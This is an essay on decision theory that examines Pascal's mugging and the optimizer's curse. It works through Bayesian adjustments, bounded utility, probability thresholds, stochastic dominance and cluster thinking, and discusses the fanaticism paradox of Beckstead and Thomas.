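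Her choice isn't necessarily bad. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is in the naive estimate, which is too optimistic about the result of the choice. If three options are all worthless, any pick is as good as another. The overestimate matters when the chosen option has a price, or when some estimates are rougher than others. Both are true for Pascal, who compares a wild guess about the Seventh Dimension with a wallet whose value he knows.

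Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The agent starts with a prior over the true values and a description of how accurate its estimates are. When the estimates come in, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value, then ranks the options by those values rather than by the raw estimates.

When the true values and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the correction halves every estimate. The highest of three estimates averages 1.20, and that option's true value averages 0.60, so halving removes the average disappointment without changing the ranking. But if the errors differ in size, the correction can change the choice. An estimate of 10 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks only to 2, so the agent should take the second option.

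Karnofsky's 2011 post for GiveWell gives an everyday example of this. One restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, and hardly anyone would rank the first above the second. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

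BeerAdvocate gives no reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews over one or a hundred. Karnofsky believes that the site once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the site lowered it. A donor has a harder problem, since she doesn't know which average to pull her estimate towards. It could be the average for deworming charities, for health charities or for all charities, and nobody has measured any of them.

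Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that this is a fatal problem for most uses of the remedy. An organisation with long records of its estimates and their results could apply it very well, but most donors have no such records. The essay borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that requires something people don't usually have. Treating all outcomes as equally probable works in some cases, but not in general. For example, the analyst tries to estimate the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain within the analyst's lifetime. The first answer is 1 in 10,000, the second is 1 in 100, and the compromise is 1 in 1,000. Correcting that figure would require knowing how wrong such figures usually are, which would be another guess.

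Karnofsky agrees that people can rarely do the calculation formally, and he relies on his intuition to supply the prior. The former analyst finds this odd, since anyone who can describe a prior can also calculate with it, and thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking and calling it Bayesian. The analyst may be right about the label, but the formal version is still useful because it can show whether a larger claim deserves a proportionally larger discount, which people judge poorly by instinct.

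### Karnofsky's formula

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. Measure the value of an action in units that give the agent's prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the action's value at X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule takes an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance:

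corrected value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (s² + 1).

An accurate estimate survives almost intact, and a very rough one hardly counts. Karnofsky supposes that a mugger's figure is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, and he sets s equal to X. This gives

corrected value = X / (X² + 1).

The corrected value is 0.5 at X = 1, about 0.1 at X = 10 and about 0.01 at X = 100, so beyond 1, a bigger claim has a lower corrected value. Karnofsky welcomes this result, since he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and far more than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

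Ad hoc discounts don't behave this way. A donor might think it very cautious to assume a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless. But if the estimate is a million units, her expected value is still 100 units, whereas the formula gives a millionth of a unit. Dividing the corrected value by X gives the credence she should have had in the estimate, which is 1/(X² + 1). For large claims, this credence falls as fast as 1/N², which is more than fast enough to meet the condition on N × p(N).

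An agent who uses the formula never pays more than 0.5 for an unsupported promise. A claimant who asks for less can still succeed if he keeps his promise modest. If he asks for 0.1, the agent will pay for any promised payoff between about 0.1 and 9.9, and a promise of 1 works best.

The ceiling depends on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is 1,000 instead of 1, the corrected value peaks at 500, when X is 1,000. Karnofsky criticises people who take rough estimates more or less literally on the grounds that their prior is weak. The formula supports his criticism, because even a weak prior eventually outweighs an estimate whose error grows with its size.

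An agent that corrects for error can still be persuaded by good evidence. Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated lines of analysis support, because their errors partly cancel. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 corrects to about 0.1. If 100 independent estimates of that quality average 10, the error in the average is only 1, and the corrected value is 5. A mugger can't get the same result by repeating one claim 100 times, because the repetitions aren't independent estimates.

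### What the formula assumes

The result depends heavily on setting s equal to X. If the agent instead thinks that the error has a standard deviation of 10 whatever the claim, the corrected value is X/101, which grows without limit as X increases. The claimant can then cancel the discount by stating a figure 101 times as large.

The correction still works if the error grows somewhat more slowly than Karnofsky supposes. If the error's variance is X (a standard deviation of √X), the corrected value is X/(X + 1), which never reaches 1. If the variance grows as any lower power of X, the agent will pay any price for a large enough claimed payoff.

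Assuming an error as large as the claim seems reasonable when a stranger offers no evidence, since he could have named any number. It is less obviously reasonable for a figure that somebody has researched. The agent must also judge the error for herself, because a claimant who can name any payoff can also say that it is accurate to within ten units. If she accepts that, she is back to dividing by 101.

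The normal prior is the other assumption. It makes extreme values fantastically rare, so one might suspect that it does all the work. A standard Cauchy prior is a harsher test, because the probability of a true value above x falls only in proportion to 1/x. There is no simple formula for the corrected value in that case, but one can integrate numerically:

| Estimate X | Normal prior, error X | Normal prior, error 10 | Cauchy prior, error X |
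|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 | 0.95 |

The Cauchy column is a new calculation, not a published result. The corrected value no longer falls as the claim grows but levels off at about 0.953, so the claimant still gains almost nothing by claiming a larger payoff.

The Cauchy prior is a borderline case. If the probability of a value above x fell only in proportion to 1/√x, the corrected value would grow roughly as √X, and the claimant would succeed by exaggerating. Karnofsky has said that it is crucial whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. This is nearly the same requirement as before, and an agent who meets it by correcting her estimates must justify her prior just as much as an agent who doubts the mugger directly.

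Karnofsky also says that his analysis extends to log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal curve. These suit quantities that range over many orders of magnitude. But correcting the logarithm doesn't cap the expected value. If the logarithm has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate of the logarithm has a standard error of 1, then a claim of X has an expected value of about 1.28 × √X after correction. For a claim of a million, that is nearly 1,300. To keep the corrected value low, the agent has to assume that the error grows with the claim on the logarithmic scale too. If a claim of a million could easily be off by a factor of a million in either direction, its corrected value is about 1.8, close to the prior average of 1.65.

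### Replies to Karnofsky

One of Karnofsky's charts combines his standard prior with an estimate of 10 that has an error of only 1, giving a corrected value of 5. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the prior and the estimate couldn't both be right, because each gives almost no probability to the values that the other makes likely. If the agent has described her prior and her error correctly, she will see an estimate that high about one time in a trillion. Yudkowsky thought that someone who gets such a result should admit to being confused instead of accepting the midpoint.

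This is good advice, though it doesn't touch the formula for muggings. With an error of 10, an estimate of 10 is nothing unusual.

Kaas (2013) wrote the most detailed reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, to defend charities that try to prevent human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of these charities, paid him to write it. Karnofsky had criticised the institute's work on artificial intelligence. Kaas acknowledges the payment in the post, and readers can check his arguments without trusting him.

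Kaas warns against counting the prior twice. Suppose a researcher gets a raw estimate of 10 with an error of 1, applies the correction, and reports 5. A reader who takes the 5 for a raw estimate will halve it again and conclude that the action is worth 2.5. Pascal could make the same mistake. His figure of 100 utils already includes a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, which he reached by doubting the mugger. Before correcting the 100, he has to know how much that doubt has already lowered it.

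Kaas grants that a high value can still be unlikely after a high estimate. In his example, a charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 4,999 in 10,000 chance of being worth nothing, a 5,000 in 10,000 chance of being worth 1, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100. An analysis that gives the right answer half the time, and otherwise gives one of the three values at random, comes out at 100. That result is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is not, but it raises the charity's expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54, most of which still comes from the possibility that metawidgets are worth 1.

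The example works because a payoff of 100 is too small to outweigh odds of 1 in 10,000. If the best outcome were worth a million with the same prior, it would decide the calculation before anyone did an analysis. Kaas therefore argues that a sceptical prior is not enough for Karnofsky to reject a charity that might affect the whole human future. The prior would have to be so extreme that it nearly ruled out such a charity in advance.

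A normal prior is that extreme, since it makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 5 × 10^21 times less probable than an average one. Kaas asks readers to imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if people can secure an astronomically valuable future, and is otherwise fair. If an agent started with odds like those against such a future, they would still be billions to one against after 40 heads in a row, and she would need about 72 to reach even odds. Most people would change their minds after far fewer heads.

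The normal prior has also made bad predictions. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich countries. A normal prior gives a charity odds of one in tens of thousands of being more than four standard deviations above the median, and one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven above it. Shulman also showed that the prior has an absurd implication for the future. If humanity has a good chance of lasting a long time, then some past efforts, such as tracking asteroids, were immensely valuable. Under the prior, no charity is immensely valuable, so we could conclude that humanity is doomed without looking at any asteroids. The same fault led Yudkowsky's physicist to reject good equations because too many lives depended on them.

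Heavy-tailed priors avoid these predictions but support Karnofsky's argument much less. Kaas considers one in which a charity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and a 1 in a million chance of saving at least 100,000. The second outcome saves 100 times as many lives and has a prior 1,000 times smaller, so the evidence for it needs to be only about ten times stronger to make up the difference. Donors routinely find evidence good enough to identify charities of the first kind.

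Karnofsky replied in a comment on Kaas's post that he had never meant to rule out such charities. He thinks his adjustment defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong argument that it can make a difference. He also denied that a tiny prior stops someone from learning. If a person is about to draw a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, you must give some of the possible numbers a probability of 10^−100 or less, but you believe him straight away when he announces one of them.

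This is true, but it helps only with some kinds of evidence. A person who misreported his random number would have about 10^100 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely announce any particular one, so his announcement is extremely strong evidence for the number he gives. A mugger can make his claim just as easily when it is false, so its probability stays as tiny as it was before he spoke.

Nick Beckstead suggested saving the adjustment in a different way, by making the prior cover all the effects of an action, including remote ones. Saving a child's life may slightly speed up economic growth or change the risk of a later disaster, and if the future is very large, those effects are large too. Ordinary charity and charity aimed at preventing extinction may then be much closer in value than they look, and a sceptical prior about the gap no longer implies that humanity is doomed. He also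 wanted the prior to describe the good that people could reasonably have expected from an action at the time. A few spectacular successes don't refute such a prior, just as a few soaring shares don't prove that investors had underpriced them.

The two sides disagree less about the mugger than the title of Kaas's post might suggest. Kaas says that nobody has to support the first charity that names a sufficiently large number. They disagree about how quickly the prior should fall as the claimed payoff grows, and past charities can't settle that for payoffs trillions of times larger than any of them achieved.

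### Pascal plans for the next mugger

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) applies the idea to Pascal's credence instead of the value of the whole deal. His dialogue begins just after Pascal has lost his wallet. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who maximise expected utility, and asks what he will do when he meets the next mugger. Pascal agrees to choose a plan now and stick to it.

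Pascal's evidence supports some probability that the mugger is honest, but in a dark alley Pascal may misjudge it. Mistaking 10^−19 for 10^−16 is enough to make a bad deal look like a good one.

Arnauld starts with two equally common types of mugger. Given how they look, High muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and Low muggers have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his guess about a mugger's type is no better than a coin toss. Whichever type he guesses, the average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate of that chance, then promises a payoff large enough that, by his estimate, handing over a wallet worth 1 util has an expected return of 1.5 utils.

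If Pascal judges the man to be High, the offer is 1.5 × 10^16 happy days. He now values that at only about 0.75 utils, so he should plan to refuse. If he judges the man to be Low, the offer is 1.5 × 10^20 days, which he now values at about 7,500 utils, so he should plan to accept. He therefore plans to pay the mugger only if he trusts him less.

Pascal protests that if he knows his judgment is worthless, he should ignore it and keep his original credence of about 5 × 10^−17. Arnauld agrees that he could do this in such a simple case. But a real Pascal can tell honest people from dishonest ones to some extent, so he should adjust his credence a little, and he may get the size of the adjustment wrong. The simple model also gives him little protection against generous muggers. It halves the value of a High offer, so he would still accept one that looked worth 100 utils.

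Arnauld's second model measures probabilities in log odds. For probabilities this small, that is effectively the power of ten, so 10^−16 becomes −16. Pascal's errors follow a normal curve on this scale, so he is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors don't balance out once he converts his guesses back into probabilities. The average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the middle figure. Russell thinks this is a principled reason to expect people to overestimate tiny probabilities.

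Before the meeting, Pascal expects his evidence to support a probability centred on 10^−16, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. His own error has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Russell reports that if Pascal then estimates 10^−12, he should divide the estimate by 225. He would then refuse a mugger who offers a hundredfold return and accept one who offers a thousandfold return. If he estimates 10^−20, he should multiply the estimate by about 1,500.

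Those factors don't follow from the assumptions. Combining the prior with Pascal's estimate of 10^−12 gives a new median of 10^−14.77, with a standard deviation of 1.66 orders of magnitude. This alone would cut his estimate by a factor of nearly 600. But the expected payoff depends on the average probability, which with that much spread is about 1,540 times the median. The full correction therefore raises his estimate from 10^−12 to about 2.6 × 10^−12.

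| Pascal's estimate | Russell's factor | Factor that follows from the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | Divide by about 5,000 | Divide by about 9 |
| 10^−12 | Divide by 225 | Multiply by about 2.6 |
| 10^−20 | Multiply by about 1,500 | Multiply by about 900,000 |

(The draft has a placeholder where the link to its code should be, so it is hard to say where the difference comes from.)

Pascal is much less well protected on the recalculated figures. His average credence before he meets anyone is about 4 × 10^−12. He should lower estimates above that figure and raise those below it, and about nine in ten will fall below it. He should turn down a hundredfold return only when he estimates the chance of honesty at more than about 3 in a billion, which will happen in roughly one meeting in fifty.

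Russell's odd conclusion survives the recalculation. Pascal still resolves to refuse muggers who seem especially honest and to pay those who seem especially suspicious, even though he trusts the second group less. After correction, a man whom he first gave a 10^−20 chance of being honest is still about 290 times less likely to be honest than one whom he gave a 10^−12 chance. But each mugger sets his promise in inverse proportion to Pascal's first estimate, so the more suspicious man promises 100 million times as much. This more than offsets his lower corrected probability, so his offer has the higher expected value.

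An agent that lowers surprisingly high estimates because they are probably too high should also raise surprisingly low ones, which are probably too low. A mugger who understood this would try to look as untrustworthy as possible and then promise more.

Russell concludes that Pascal's problem remains in theory. Allowing for errors changes which payoffs are large enough for Pascal to accept, but some always are, because the correction to his credence is always finite and does not depend on N. With a corrected credence of 2.6 × 10^−12, he will give up one happy day for a promise of more than about 380 billion.

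Some donors must choose between nets that are known to prevent malaria and a speculative project that might benefit far more people. Russell says they should scale down their estimates for long shots, up to a point, and scale up any that are surprisingly low. The size of the correction depends on what kinds of mistakes they make, and Arnauld reminds Pascal that he may be wrong about his utilities too. Since the recalculated model raises most estimates, it gives these donors no general reason to prefer the nets. But if they have good grounds for a large discount, that discount may well decide their choice, because no one will respond to the corrected figure by claiming a larger payoff.

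## Should the decision rule limit what one payoff can do?

To justify refusing even the audited lottery ticket, a person has to change the rule that turns probabilities and payoffs into choices, because better priors and corrected estimates don't justify the refusal.

Several rules limit how much a single payoff can contribute to an expected value. Under such a rule, a claimant can no longer persuade the agent just by claiming a larger payoff, but he may still be able to raise her credence, make more claims, or change how she groups them.

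### A ceiling on utility

An agent has bounded utility if no outcome is worth more to her than some ceiling B. If her credence in a claim is p, the claim then adds at most p × B to her expected value, however large the claimed payoff is. With a ceiling of 10^9 units and a credence of 10^−6, it adds at most 1,000 units.

The ceiling needn't be abrupt. She could, for example, value a benefit of N units at N × B/(N + B), which is nearly N when N is small and nearly B when N is huge:

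| Stated payoff N | Expected gain without a ceiling | Expected gain with a ceiling of 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10^6 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 10^9 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10^12 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 10^100 | 10^94 | 1,000 |

Once the claimed payoff passes a trillion, adding zeros gains the claimant almost nothing. But he can still get her to give up nearly 1,000 units for a story she thinks is almost certainly false. If a unit is a happy day, she gives up more than two and a half good years.

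The ceiling works well against stories she finds incredible. At Pascal's credence of 10^−16, it makes the mugger's offer worth about a ten-millionth of a day, and the lottery ticket is worth no more than that. It does little against believable lies. If she gave a promise a credence of 1 in 1,000, she would need a ceiling of 1,000 days to refuse to give up one day for it, and hardly anyone thinks that three more good years are the best thing that could happen.

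A claimant who knows about the ceiling will therefore try to raise p, as he would against a leverage penalty. A conjuring trick that makes her ten times more confident raises the most he can charge to 10,000 units. Once a promise comes close to the ceiling, he also gains more by making it believable than by making it bigger, so he will choose a more ordinary story, such as the brewery in Balfour's pub rather than the Seventh Dimension.

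He can also recruit other people to make promises. Suppose 100 people with unrelated stories each promise something close to the ceiling and ask for 999 units, and she gives each story a credence of 10^−6. Even the last promise is worth about 999.9 units to her, more than the 999 requested, because she is almost certain that the others were lying and that she is still far below her ceiling. She therefore pays all 100 people, a total of 99,900 units, and has a 99.99% chance of getting nothing back.

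Despite this, an expected-utility maximiser needs a ceiling on utility if she wants to be able to refuse long shots. Without one, the threshold c/p is finite however large the sure good c is. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that she is then committed to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. She can adopt a ceiling on utility and still believe that goodness itself has no limit. For example, she may think that every extra year of life is as good as the last but assign each one less utility, which amounts to extreme caution about risk.

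That caution also affects ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10^10 years of happy life would bring someone very close to the upper limit of her utility. She must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery, and the second gives her either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. Since the extra happy years add almost nothing to her utility, she may choose the first toss to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

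Yudkowsky's original mugger threatened deaths, so the agent also needs a limit on how much a bad outcome can count. Beckstead and Thomas find this limit even harder to accept than one on good outcomes, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

A ceiling can even make an agent favor long shots. In another of their cases, the people of Utopia have good records of a happy past, but their historians can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Suppose that, if the past was good, the world is so close to the ceiling that an extra benefit to one person adds only 10^−12 units of utility. A policy that helps all 10 billion people if the past was good then adds about 0.01 units in expectation. If the conspiracy is real, the same benefit to one person adds a full unit. At a credence of 1 in 1,000, a policy that helps just 100 people, and only if the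 conspiracy is real, therefore adds 0.1 units in expectation, so the agent chooses it over helping everyone. This gives a dishonest claimant a new way to manipulate an agent near her ceiling, by persuading her that the world is much worse than she thinks.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent could instead leave her utilities unchanged and ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Monton, who defended it in 2019, named it "Nicolausian discounting". With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, she can ignore both Pascal's mugger and the lottery ticket, however large the possible payoff.

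Giving small probabilities less weight doesn't stop the mugger unless the weight is zero, because he can make up for any smaller weight by claiming a larger payoff. The philosopher Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Beckstead and Thomas consider the best-defended rival to expected utility, replaces each probability p in a simple gamble like the mugger's with a function r(p). If r(p) is p², a credence of 10^−6 counts as 10^−12, and the mugger has to claim a payoff a million times larger to have the same effect.

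Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is attractive because it changes few decisions. An agent that does this will usually still take a coin-toss bet when the bet has the higher expected value, whereas an agent that caps the value of payoffs may choose the safe option.

But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the devil offers someone a 50% chance of ten more happy years. That probability is far above the threshold if "ten happy years" is one outcome, but if each way of spending those years is a separate outcome, every one of them may fall below it, and the rule then treats the offer as worthless. In the extreme case, a random process picks a length of life anywhere between zero and one year, so each exact length has a probability of zero and the rule ignores every outcome.

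In Pascal's mugging, too, Pascal could dismiss almost any promise by dividing it into enough versions that each one's probability falls below the threshold. The mugger could reply by grouping together every story in which Pascal is rewarded for paying, until their total probability passes the threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having the agent rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best before discarding any. She sets aside the best outcomes up to a total probability of, say, 1 in 100,000, and does the same with the worst. She then calculates the expected value of the rest and uses the discarded tails only to break ties. This "tail discounting" gives the same answer however finely she divides an outcome such as ten happy years.

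Discarding a probability of 1 in 100,000 also makes the claimant's success depend on whether the agent's credence in his claim exceeds that threshold. At or below it, he gets nothing. At 1.1 in 100,000, a probability of one in a million remains, so he succeeds if he states a payoff more than about a million times the price he asks. Nothing limits the payoff he can state, so he can ask for everything she has. A ceiling of B on payoffs would limit him to p × B, where p is her credence.

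A mugger can cross the probability threshold by joining other muggers, without becoming any more believable himself. Suppose eleven muggers have unrelated stories, and the agent gives each story a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If they come one at a time, she ignores them. If they come together and ask for a single payment, the chance that at least one is honest is about 1.1 in 100,000, and she has to take the offer seriously.

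The same problem arises without a mugger. Suppose a seat belt would save a driver from serious injury on one trip in a million. If she ignores chances that small and decides trip by trip, she never wears it, yet over 50,000 trips she has about a 5% chance of needing it. She can avoid this by choosing one policy for all her trips. But then she should arguably also choose one policy for all muggers, and the probabilities of their claims add up in the same way.

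The rule also ranks options strangely near the threshold. If the probability of creating 10^80 good lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, the rule treats that chance as no better than a chance of creating one good life with a probability just above it. No threshold seems to exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else, though Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague threshold might soften the problem.

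### Dominance in an uncertain world

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* also puts a limit on long shots, but derives it from a principle that nearly every decision theorist accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and a higher chance for at least one level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates, because both give a 50% chance of at least $1 but only the $2 ticket gives any chance of $2. Tarsney proposes that an option is rational as long as no alternative dominates it.

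On its own, this principle is far too lax. It allows someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney shows that the principle becomes much stricter for an agent who cares about the total good in the world and doesn't know how much there already is.

Suppose she can take a gamble that saves two lives if a fair coin lands heads and loses one life if it lands tails. For any given level of total good, heads brings the world up to that level if it was less than two lives short, and tails brings it below if it had met the level or exceeded it by less than one life. Because the coin is fair, the gamble improves her chance of reaching the level whenever the world is more likely to be within two lives below it than within one life above it.

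The lower strip is twice as wide, so it holds more probability as long as her probability density changes by no more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. If this condition holds everywhere, the gamble dominates doing nothing. A normal distribution doesn't meet the condition far from its centre, where its density falls by larger and larger factors over the same distance. A distribution with exponential or heavier tails meets it if it is wide enough.

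Tarsney calculates how close this comes to expected value. He assumes a distribution with exponential tails in which the agent is 95% sure that the good she can't affect is within 500 lives' worth of some central figure. The gamble still has a 50% chance of costing a life, but its chance of saving two can vary. Its expected value is positive if that chance is above 25%, and dominance requires it to be above about 25.2%. When the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two, the thresholds are 0.025% and 0.30%, so dominance requires a probability twelve times as high as expected value does. His formula gives the same 0.30% threshold for dominance with any larger prize, including 3^^^3 lives.

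A choice between saving one life for certain and taking a long shot shows why. Saving the one life helps the world reach a given level only if the world would otherwise fall short by less than one life. If the agent's uncertainty spans about s lives, the chance of that is roughly 1/s. A successful long shot covers almost any shortfall once its prize is much larger than s, so enlarging the prize further adds very little. The long shot therefore dominates only if its probability is above roughly 1/s.

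Tarsney thinks s should be at least 10^9 for an agent who cares about the whole universe, since cosmologists know of no upper limit to its size. The threshold is then about 10^−9 or lower. A 10^−30 chance of enabling 10^52 future lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, but the agent may reasonably save one person instead.

The claimant can again try to raise her credence or make several claims at once, since Tarsney's threshold applies to the total probability of a set of outcomes. He could also try to widen her uncertainty about the universe. If he widens it from 10^9 lives to 10^17, the threshold falls to about 10^−17, which is below Pascal's credence, and a big enough promise could then oblige her to pay.

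Even below the threshold, the principle permits her either to refuse or to pay. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because under it extreme long shots are neither better nor worse than safe options. A person may welcome that freedom, but Yudkowsky's machine would still need a way to choose.

### Weighing perspectives

Karnofsky developed his alternative to a single expected-value calculation through his work comparing charities. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) distinguishes two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker combines her best guesses into one model and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighs their conclusions by how robust they are. Robustness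 here means roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information and a better model.

In his example, a donor compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. As a sequence thinker, she estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then discounts each estimate for what could be wrong with it. She cuts the vaccination figure by 50% twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts the space figure by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times as high, which it easily could be if it counts all the people who might ever live in space.

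A cluster thinker limits how much an uncertain estimate can affect her decision before she looks at its size. If a doubtful argument concludes that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, she gives it no more weight than if the figure were 10. Because she knows that people can manipulate such figures or get them wrong, she responds to them less, much as a designer makes a rule less responsive to data that agents can game.

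Karnofsky's main defence is that long calculations often omit something. He mentions Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival, which depends on ten propositions that Hanson rates at 50% to 80% likely each. At 65% each, the probability that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of them instead had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 1 in 5 million. Omitting a condition usually makes a plan look better than it is, which worsens the optimizer's curse. Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems combine several models, and that if one differs from the rest by a factor of 10^10, they treat the difference as a probable coding error.

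He admits that the rule is hard to state precisely. It can also give the same weight to "this charity seems better run" as to "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". If the 200 billion figure is correct, a donor who ignores its size does far less good than they could.

A median offers one way to make part of the idea precise. Suppose perspectives with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% rate the space charity at 0.5, 0.8 and 100,000 times the value of the vaccination charity. The weighted mean is about 25,000, but the weighted median is 0.8 and would stay there if the highest rating fell to 10. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds that picking the option with the highest median completely avoids domination by low-credence theories, while a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the weight at each end, does so only partly. The paper is about people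 who are unsure which ethical theory is true, but its rules could apply to perspectives as well. In the example, trimming 10% from each end still leaves a mean of about 18,750, because the extreme perspective has more weight than the trimming removes.

A claimant who faces a cluster thinker gains nothing by inflating his figure, so he has to make it look more robust or find more perspectives that support it. He can do this honestly by producing evidence, which is what Karnofsky wants, or dishonestly by paying for five reports that repeat one guess in different words. The cluster thinker has to notice that the five reports represent a single perspective, but she has no general rule for counting perspectives, just as the agent with a threshold had no rule for dividing up outcomes.

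A cluster thinker with Pascal's utilities would also buy the lottery ticket, unless some other perspective weighed heavily against it. Karnofsky says that cluster thinking and sequence thinking agree when an expected-value calculation is robust enough, and a calculation that engineers and auditors have checked surely is.

### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

Refusing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff has drawbacks under any decision rule. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying woman whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and cuts her chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than a 1 in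 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and she dies that night.

Each trade looked like an improvement, but the result looks terrible. The general argument goes like this:

1. Start with any good for certain.
2. Suppose that a slight fall in probability can always be made up by a large enough increase in the payoff. Then some larger payoff, at a slightly lower probability, is better than the sure good.
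3. Repeat the step. A finite number of slight falls takes the probability from 1 to any positive number, however small.
4. Suppose also that "better than" is transitive, so that if one prospect is better than another, and that one is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Then the final long shot is better than the sure good.

The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Avoiding it requires either denying step 2, which they call timidity, or giving up transitivity. An agent with a ceiling is timid because, near the ceiling, no larger prize can justify even a slight extra risk. Tail discounting is timid at the threshold. Tarsney's principle is also timid, since it permits the agent to stop trading at some point.

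Giving up transitivity exposes her to another kind of exploitation. If she prefers a first option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, a trader can charge her a small fee for each swap to an option she prefers, until she has paid several fees and holds the option she started with. Cluster thinking can produce circular preferences like these if she compares options in pairs and goes with the majority of her perspectives, because three perspectives can rank three charities in three different orders.

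Timidity is harder to accept in some cases than in the devil's. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives with a probability of 0.1. An engineer can change it to save 10,000 lives, but in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. This seems a clear improvement, since it adds a 9.9% chance of saving 9,000 more people and only a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. The engineer then makes 999 more changes, each of which multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. The machine now saves 10^1,003 lives with a probability of 0.099 and nobody otherwise. A timid agent who thinks this is no better than the original machine must say that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

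*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post about Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, argues that nobody has to choose between these drawbacks. It treats decision theory as a tool that people can set aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox, as they did without it for most of history. A person who laughs at the mugger does roughly this, but she needs some idea of when to stop calculating. If she stops whenever someone mentions a huge value, the claimant decides when she stops. A machine that can only calculate can't follow the advice at all.

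### Two arguments for fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad option. Beckstead and Thomas don't go that far, but one of their objections to timidity provides an argument for it. In this example, N is a trillion times as large as n, and the probability p is more than a trillion times as large as q:

| | Lives with probability p | Lives with probability q | Lives otherwise |
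|---|---|---|---|
| A distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | n | 0 | 0 |
| Her cautious option | 0 | n | 0 |
| Her ambitious option | N | 0 | 0 |
| Galaxy plus cautious option | n | n | 0 |
| Galaxy plus ambitious option | n + N | 0 | 0 |

In her own galaxy, the ambitious option is obviously better, since it gives a much higher chance of creating far more good lives. But once she adds the lives in the distant galaxy, she is comparing n lives at a probability of p + q with a vastly larger number at the slightly lower probability p. For some values of n, p and q, a timid theory doesn't rank the larger number higher, so her choice at home depends on a galaxy she can't affect.

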